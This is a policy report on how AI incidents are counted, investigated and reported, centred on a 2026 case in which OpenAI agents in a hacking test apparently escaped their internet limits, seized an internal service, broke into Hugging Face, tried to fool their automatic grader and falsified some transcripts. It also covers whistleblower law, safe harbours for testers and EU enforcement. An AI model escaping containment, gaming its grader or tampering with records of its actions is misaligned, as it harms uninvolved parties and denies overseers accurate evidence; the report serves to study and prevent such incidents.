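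### What public incident databases can count

Volunteers and international bodies already collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so the deletion of the Swedish television season would qualify even if it turned out that the agent had not caused it. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media and counts only harm that has happened.

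These databases are good at showing that a type of failure has occurred. A hospital buying a chatbot, for example, can search them for wrong doses and add the cases it finds to its own tests. But they are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because they leave out incidents that nobody publicised and don't count the times a system worked properly. If entries double in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, or people may be using it twice as much.

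Two overlapping lists allow a rough estimate of how many incidents neither one recorded. Suppose one list has 120 incidents from last year, another has 80, and 24 appear on both. Together they record 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 incidents. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 80, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 120 ÷ 0.3 = 400, and 224 are on neither list. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

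Because of chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 280 to 500. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent. If the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, both lists will probably include the dramatic cases and miss the dull ones. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate too low. If independent lists of the same size would have shared only 12 incidents, the estimate would be 120 × 80 ÷ 12 = 800.

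Some incidents also have no chance of reaching the press. The estimate of 400 could be right for incidents that journalists might hear about, while companies quietly dealt with another 600. The two lists would look the same whether the real total was 400 or 1,000.

Missed matches cause the opposite error. If the lists use different names for the same events and a researcher misses 8 of the 24 matches, the estimate rises from 400 to 600. But with two lists of press reports, shared sources are usually the bigger problem, so it is safer to treat 400 as a minimum than as a best guess.

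METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 provides a third list, one that doesn't depend on journalists. It documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and a lot of non-public information. Researchers could check how many of the 44 incidents appeared in a public database. But the list covers only a few companies and what they chose to share, so it can't be used to estimate an incident rate for the industry.

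### An accident investigator for AI

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its findings, but it can't fine anyone. It recommends changes, and the aviation regulator decides whether to order them. The law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

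This separation makes it easier for people to admit mistakes. An engineer who ignored a warning will say more to an investigator who wants to prevent the next accident than to one who is preparing a prosecution. The separation doesn't give the company immunity, since regulators and victims can still gather their own evidence and go to court. But victims may resent a public body that establishes what happened and then can't help them prove it. A law for AI could let courts use the factual record (logs, test results and the sequence of events) and exclude only the investigator's opinion on the cause.

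After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena called for a federal body of this type in an article quoted by Common Dreams. They wanted it to have the power to compel documents and testimony, staff who could examine the systems involved, and freedom to work with outside experts such as METR. Only Congress could grant these powers.

METR's own proposal, which needs no new law, is for companies to track incidents in which agents misbehave and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. In some cases they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks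 or months, so METR suggests starting with a narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts.

AI investigators can run a saved model thousands of times, changing one condition at a time, whereas aviation investigators can't repeat a crash with the same aircraft. They would need plenty of computing power, and either the developer's cooperation or a legal order to obtain the model.

The alternative is to use existing regulators. A medicines regulator knows which doses are dangerous, and an ambulance inspector knows how fast an ambulance should arrive. In most incidents with ordinary AI products, that knowledge will matter at least as much as knowledge of the model. These bodies also have staff, legal powers and a relationship with the industry, which a new agency would need years to build.

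If the same model update caused one failure in a hospital, one in a bank and one in a school, three regulators would each see a single odd event, and none would know about the other two. A central office could connect the failures if every regulator had to send it a copy of each incident report. It could also lend the regulators people who understand AI. No sector regulator covers accidents inside AI developers, so a small national investigator could take those cases and the ones that cross sectors, and leave the rest to the regulators. Existing testing centres have some of the right expertise, but CAISI, the American centre, would need much stronger protection from the White House before anyone could rely on its findings about a politically favoured company.

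### How the system handled the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents running on its models when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems entirely on their own.

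The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI later published.

| Date | What happened | What people did about it |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents tried to get around limits on their internet access, left one another messages and eventually succeeded | An internal team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
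| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose models were responsible | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
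| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to discover the connection | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the attack | It promised a technical report |

OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but staff looked into it and let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. The worst failure was in how people assessed the warnings. More alerts would not have fixed that, but a rule that any unauthorised activity outside a test's boundaries stops the test might have.

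#### Disclosure in instalments

The public first heard of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, and said it had informed law enforcement. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, it first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company completed the analysis with a model it ran on its own computers. A public investigator would also need a suitable model ready in advance.

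Later disclosures added a lot of information. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face and said one of the models was unreleased. A week later it added that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Around the same time, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which was discussed in Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report then traced the warning signs back to May. OpenAI may have released each fact soon after confirming it, but someone who read only the first statement would have thought the trouble began in July. This is a good reason to require a second report after the first notice.

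#### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm of a scale or kind that the attack didn't cause. The fourth requires a model to have used deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit this behavior, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. They thought the attack might meet some of the fourth category's conditions but doubted that it met all of them.

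At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. On 26 August, outside investigators published evidence that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions and had sometimes succeeded. This strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, but not necessarily the one about catastrophic risk. OpenAI found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have passed in early August. The law makes the duty to report depend on facts that outsiders could learn only through an investigation, which nobody had to conduct.

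European rules may be stricter here. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the public might not hear of them.

On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack took place during a structured test, so it would probably be exempt. The draft predated any disclosure by either company. In August the White House had a chance to fill the gap with its voluntary framework, but Axios found that the final copy had no process for public incident reporting.

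OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it once opposed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* also reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's statement. It is hard to know whether they would have disclosed them without the publicity.

#### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from the security company CrowdStrike and other experts. It retained some of them to assist its lawyers, a common arrangement that can keep their working papers out of court. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved.

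METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems or OpenAI's handling of the incident.

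The investigators still found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the automatic marker worked, so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool the marker.

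The agents had also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. The investigators had some 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. When the investigators complained that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided more. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

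METR's staff also acknowledge that concern about future access influenced some of their decisions on drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. An investigator with a legal right to enter wouldn't have this concern, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

Officials with the power to demand evidence acted later, and most of them were trying to establish who was liable. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states were demanding information from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. California opened an investigation in September and announced its own subpoena at the start of October, amid reports of a federal inquiry into several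 developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The case may make more documents public, but until it ends, it also gives everyone at OpenAI a reason to say as little as possible. A separate accident investigator would avoid that problem.

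#### What remains unknown

A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation (MacKenzie, in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Such an investigation could start with how OpenAI handled the warnings, which METR wasn't allowed to examine. The public knows that staff let the test continue on 27 June, but not what information they had, whether they could have stopped it on their own authority, or whether anyone disagreed. It also doesn't know whether the team that saw agents reach the internet in May told the people on call in June.

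The cause in training is also uncertain. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. It has searched millions of records of past training and tests to support its account. The explanation is plausible, and METR also found that many of the agents had impossible tasks. But nobody outside OpenAI has checked its analysis of its training data, so nobody else can say how likely the behaviour is to return in a later model. An investigator could test OpenAI's explanation by running the saved models with the impossible questions removed, but would have to question the people who were there to find out what happened on 27 June.

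## Protecting employees and outside researchers who find problems

OpenAI's staff could probably answer the open questions about 27 June. A company can leave such answers out of its report, and an auditor may not think to ask for them. In a statement from Senator Coons's office (2025), Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said AI companies' employees should be protected because they see dangerous practices at first hand. An engineer can name a data set missing from the list the auditor received, or find the draft in which a problem was described as "serious" before the wording was changed to "minor".

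Outside researchers know less than employees, but the company doesn't choose their questions. A children's doctor could discover the health chatbot's wrong doses in an evening. Casper and colleagues recount how users discovered that Bing Chat threatened people. Bommasani and colleagues expect whistleblower protections and safe harbours (promises not to punish honest research) to reveal information that developers don't disclose themselves.

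### What keeps people quiet

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), OpenAI backed down after the press reported the dispute. Kokotajlo and 12 other current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The letter, as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, said that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were "not yet regulated".

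Retaliation is often hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. A cautious colleague may decide not to raise concerns of their own.

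Outside researchers don't work for the company, but they still need an account to test its models. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so a researcher who tries to make a chatbot recommend a dangerous drug dose can lose access halfway through a study. The company could also threaten to sue for breach of contract or under anti-hacking law. Even if the researcher's university would win, its lawyers may prefer to drop the study.

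### Who may tell whom

The table compares a California law, *California SB 53* (2025), with a U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), and the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. The directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, shareholders and job applicants |
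| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of the state's frontier AI law | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger; a weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague on the risk staff who can investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act | The company, national authorities or EU bodies; the public in some cases |
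| Remedy | Damages, a court order against retaliation, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages including legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law |

California protects every employee who reports a breach of law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. Only the employees in the first row of the table are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear who these employees are. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only part of the safety team. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to try to break models.

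An employee may not know whether their employer is a frontier developer under SB 53, because that depends on how much computing power it used in training. In January 2026 the institute could name only two companies publicly known to qualify, OpenAI and xAI.

Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't see that report. But if only 12 people knew about a cancelled test, the company can probably guess who reported it, and the institute points out that the law doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify that person.

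In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people who work with a developer of general-purpose models can report problems and answer follow-up questions anonymously. The EU whistleblower directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began more than eight months later, so anyone who used the channel before then had to rely on other laws. Protection also depends on where a person works, because a European court would struggle to reinstate an engineer fired in San Francisco for reporting to the AI Office.

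Neither American text protects someone who goes to the press. The directive does, if the authorities did not act in time on an earlier report, or if the person has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. AIWI, a non-profit that Koch founded to support employees of AI companies, wants a similar rule in the federal bill.

### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer on a testing team notices that agents can leave their test environment, and thinks the agents could break into another company's computers. Nobody has broken a law yet. Sayidali and colleagues use a similar example, based on the Hugging Face attack, and find it unclear whether current law would protect the engineer.

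SB 53 lists cyberattacks without human oversight among its catastrophic risks, but the engineer would need reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold. The company's published safety framework may give the engineer a better basis for a report. If the company promised in it to contain agents during tests and hasn't done so, the engineer can report a breach of law without having to show that the harm could be that large.

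The federal bill would be more useful because it has no minimum number of victims and also covers contractors. However, it protects a report that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employer could argue that the bill doesn't cover someone who went straight to Congress without giving the company a chance to respond. An engineer could reduce this risk by telling a manager first and keeping a note of the date. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

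In Europe the engineer could probably describe the danger as a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so poor containment may itself be unlawful.

The health chatbot is a harder case under California's SB 53. As in Illinois, wrong doses that harm one patient at a time don't count as a catastrophe, and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of catastrophic risks. To be protected, an employee who reported the doses would need to find another law the company had broken. The federal bill would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, and New York already protects employees who report such dangers, even when only one person is at risk.

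Repealing a rule also narrows protection for anyone who wants to report a breach of it. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups opposed any deal that traded an end to state AI laws for federal whistleblower protection, because the problems employees reported might no longer violate any law. If Congress overrode SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework, the engineer in the first example would lose the easier of the two arguments.

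### Proving retaliation and paying for it

SB 53 puts much of the burden of proof on the employer. The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. If a judge thought there was a 60% chance of that, the company would win under the usual civil standard. But lawyers often put "clear and convincing" at around 75%, so the employee would win under SB 53. The federal bill uses the burdens of proof from an aviation law, which work in much the same way.

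A California court can also stop the retaliation during the case, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be too frightened to speak. This helps because a lawsuit can take years. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

The federal bill's double back pay would cost a company more, but may still be too little. An engineer who earned $400,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million plus interest, but Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity alone. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back equity, and propose adding a sentence that defines this as retaliation. AIWI also proposes barring employers from using confidentiality agreements to discourage reports, as a Securities and Exchange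 Commission rule already does in finance.

### What the resignations of 2026 proved

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. In posts on X he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people saw the posts overnight.

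Coxon's claims were narrower than many of those readers may have assumed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. He left after only four months, two months before his equity would have vested. Giving up the equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

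An investigator would find little to check in this warning, because it doesn't mention a skipped test, a date or a document. The most useful evidence came in a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was giving a personal view and added that Anthropic was trying its best. Still, this was an awkward admission from a senior employee, and a regulator could check it by asking Anthropic for its internal plans.

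Fortune reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment on Coxon's resignation. However, Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to the trade publication Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Nobody can prove or disprove that a culture is broken, but the person in charge of safety reports knows what earlier drafts contained and who asked for changes. An official could compare a draft with the published report and find, for example, that a failed test listed in April was missing in May. That might prove a breach of SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially misleading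 statements about following their safety frameworks. There is no public evidence that this happened at OpenAI.

Public warnings can still lead to new laws. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders cited such admissions and promised a bill to pause AI development. Legislators can act on a widely shared fear, but an enforcement agency needs the April draft as evidence. The best time for an employee to give it to an authority is before resigning, while they still know where the files are and can answer questions about them.

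### Safe harbours and the disclosure of flaws

In 2024 the researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for two kinds of safe harbour. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith. Under a technical one, it promises not to close their accounts, or gives them a quick appeal to someone independent. The proposal also has some support among sceptics, since its co-authors include Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

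A researcher needs both promises, because permission to test is of little use without an account. The promises also have to be conditional on the researcher avoiding other people's data, doing no more damage than it takes to demonstrate the flaw, and telling the company promptly.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and its promise doesn't bind anyone else. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it is unclear whether checking if an AI system gives wrong doses counts as security research. A statute could prohibit those lawsuits and account closures, and specify whether such testing is protected.

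Researchers who find a flaw usually follow coordinated disclosure. Suppose a children's doctor asks a health chatbot the same question 50 times, and nine of the answers recommend a dangerous dose. The doctor sends the developer the exact wording, the date and the answers, and they agree on a day when the doctor may publish, often 90 days later. The delay gives the developer time to fix the fault, and the agreed date prevents the developer from keeping it secret.

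The deadline works well for ordinary software. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported 376 flaws under a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and the makers fixed 351, or 93%. Developers of AI models may do worse, because they often can't fix a flaw by correcting a line of code. Repairs are also harder to confirm. If the doctor asks another 50 times and gets no dangerous answers, the model could still give them almost 6% of the time.

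The same question may also produce dangerous answers from other companies' chatbots. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared office to pass reports on to every affected developer. Without such an office, the doctor has to guess which companies to warn. Any company left out learns about the flaw on the day of publication, at the same time as people who might exploit it.

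### Access to platform data

A safe harbour lets researchers ask a system questions, but doesn't show them what happened to other users. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request such data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their data security. If they pass, the regulator orders the company to provide data for a study of risks such as harm to children or elections. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to make them.

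This route has been fully open only since October 2025. A simpler rule lets researchers study data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing that kind of research.

The Act covers an AI system only if it is part of a designated platform or search engine. It could give researchers a right to data about a chatbot built into a very large social network, but not about the same chatbot in a hospital's app. Extending the procedure to widely used AI systems would let researchers check real conversations, with names removed, for wrong drug doses. The regulator could still refuse careless applicants.

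### False alarms, secrets and overload

Employees and researchers will sometimes be wrong. An engineer may see one alarming test result and not know that another team has already fixed the fault. Whistleblower laws protect people who make such mistakes if their belief was reasonable, because few would report anything if they had to be certain. The EU whistleblower directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. A mistaken report to an official takes up some time and may put an innocent manager under suspicion, but far fewer people hear about it than about a mistaken post on X.

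Leaks are a more serious worry, because a report might contain a method for making a weapon or a way to break into a developer's servers. California exempts employees' reports from public records requests. From January 2027, its attorney general must publish a yearly summary that combines the details and removes names, but there are so few large developers that readers may guess which one it describes. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it wouldn't protect an employee who unlawfully disclosed classified material.

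Secrecy rules can also block legitimate reports. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a confidentiality clause in that contract might keep an employee who works on a military system from reporting a problem. Congress could allow such employees to report to officials with the right security clearance.

The office that receives reports may get more than it can investigate. Suppose it gets 200 reports a year, 10 of them serious, and has the staff to investigate 20. If it picks 20 at random, it will find one serious problem on average. If an expert first spends half an hour on each report and rejects 150, including two serious ones by mistake, 20 investigations picked at random from the remaining 50 will find about three. This screening takes 100 hours. A form that asks for the model version, the date, the location of the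 records and the names of other witnesses would make the screening more accurate.

California's agencies lack expertise and powers as well as time. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to order a company to change anything. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate authority, but no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An engineer could therefore follow the law fully and still not reach anyone with the power to stop the test.

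## Using the evidence in agencies and courts

When the National Transportation Safety Board recommends a safety change, the US Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing and must give detailed reasons for any refusal. Few people who produce evidence about AI can count on such a reply. An auditor can find a serious fault, or a pharmacist can report a chatbot's dangerous advice, without anyone having to decide what to do about it.

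A duty to respond has four parts: a recipient with authority, a deadline, a stated reason and an appeal. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator founded in 1887, at first lacked the necessary authority. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the commission compelled testimony and examined railway companies' books. In 1897, however, the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly given it the power to set rates. Rulings like this reduced it, in the words of a historian Caputo quotes, to "a mere collector of data". Until Congress granted the power in 1906, the commission could document an unfair rate but couldn't replace it with a fair one.

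European data protection law is a good model for complaint deadlines and appeals. A national authority must tell complainants about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months, and they can go to court if it doesn't. The EU AI Act also lets anyone complain about a breach, but it only requires authorities to take complaints into account and sets no deadline for a response.

When an agency gives reasons for a decision, an appeal court has something to check. If the agency writes, "We took no action because the fault affected only version 3, which the developer withdrew on 3 May," anyone with the version records could disprove that if it were false. No record could disprove "We have noted your concerns."

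A small office can't write a full decision on every complaint. It could be required to write one for each complaint from auditors, public testers and accident investigators, and to send everyone else a short answer that covers all complaints about the same fault.

### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections, have a model taken off the market and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

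A regulation in force since 10 August governs access to models and the choice of independent experts, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The law firm CMS noted that the draft regulation let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and the computers that host a model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. The office asked how these companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't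 answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In November, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

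The investigation may fail on a point of law. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. OpenAI said that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so the exemption might cover only that one. The AI Office could reply that a company which can't contain one model in a test isn't reducing the risks of its other models, as the Act requires. If the lawyers are right, the office will have the least authority before a model's release, when the developer knows least about it.

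Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies whether a company breaks a safety rule, ignores a request or sends a misleading answer, which gives a company with bad news a reason to hide it.

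Suppose a document would prove a breach that carries a €100 million fine, and the office has a 30% chance of discovering the document if the company withholds it. Handing it over costs the company €100 million. Withholding it has an expected cost of €30 million plus 30% of any extra fine for withholding. Handing it over is cheaper only if that extra fine exceeds about €233 million.

The office can raise the chance of discovery by comparing companies' answers with whistleblowers' reports and cloud companies' bills. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to build this capacity, because its strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The office has a small staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person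 team* (Stan, 2026).

Before being fined, accused companies also have the right to comment on preliminary findings and see the evidence in the file. In October the Commission proposed similar rules for AI systems that it supervises directly, such as those in the largest online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that only a company's outside advisers would see the file, which protects other companies' secrets. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A long investigation can be thorough, but several generations of models could appear before it ends.

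American regulators often have to persuade a judge or jury. Caputo describes a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Jarkesy*, that moved some civil penalties from agencies to courts and juries. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's long-standing power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Giving a public tester a board with fixed terms is therefore a much weaker way to protect it than it was a year ago.

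### An injured child's claim in Europe

Fines don't compensate victims, who usually have to sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defect even if they weren't careless. The harm can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data.

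Suppose the health chatbot goes on sale in January 2027. An update in March stops it asking the patient's age, and in April it recommends an adult dose of a painkiller for a small child. This time no pharmacist notices, and the child's liver is damaged. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that the January version was safe, because the directive makes manufacturers responsible for updates they control.

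The developer's best defence may be that bad advice isn't a defective product. The directive's preamble says information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim over an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The parents could reply that every reader got the same column, whereas the chatbot's software generated this answer from what they typed, and the update made it generate a bad one. The parents' argument seems better, but the court hasn't decided the question for chatbots.

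The parents then need the developer's records. A court must order disclosure once they have presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A copy of the conversation and the hospital's diagnosis should be enough. They could ask for records of the March change, the tests that preceded it and earlier complaints about children's doses. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so they probably wouldn't get the model's weights. It can also require the developer to present the material in an understandable form, which would help the parents if the test output runs to 40,000 lines.

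Trade secrets don't block disclosure, because the court can restrict who reads a document, close part of a hearing or remove sensitive passages from the transcript. Under these conditions, the parents' expert could study the hidden instructions without a competitor seeing them.

The parents must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court makes some presumptions in their favour.

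| What the parents establish | What the court presumes | In the chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds the tests of the March update |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | A rule for medical software required tests on children's doses |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect | The chatbot recommended ten times the adult maximum |
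| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link | Overdoses of this painkiller typically damage the liver |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model gave this answer |

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the child's liver disease began in February. The presumption in the last row is the most important for AI because it lets victims win without explaining how a model works internally. They still have to show that a defect was likely, and experts will disagree about how much evidence that takes.

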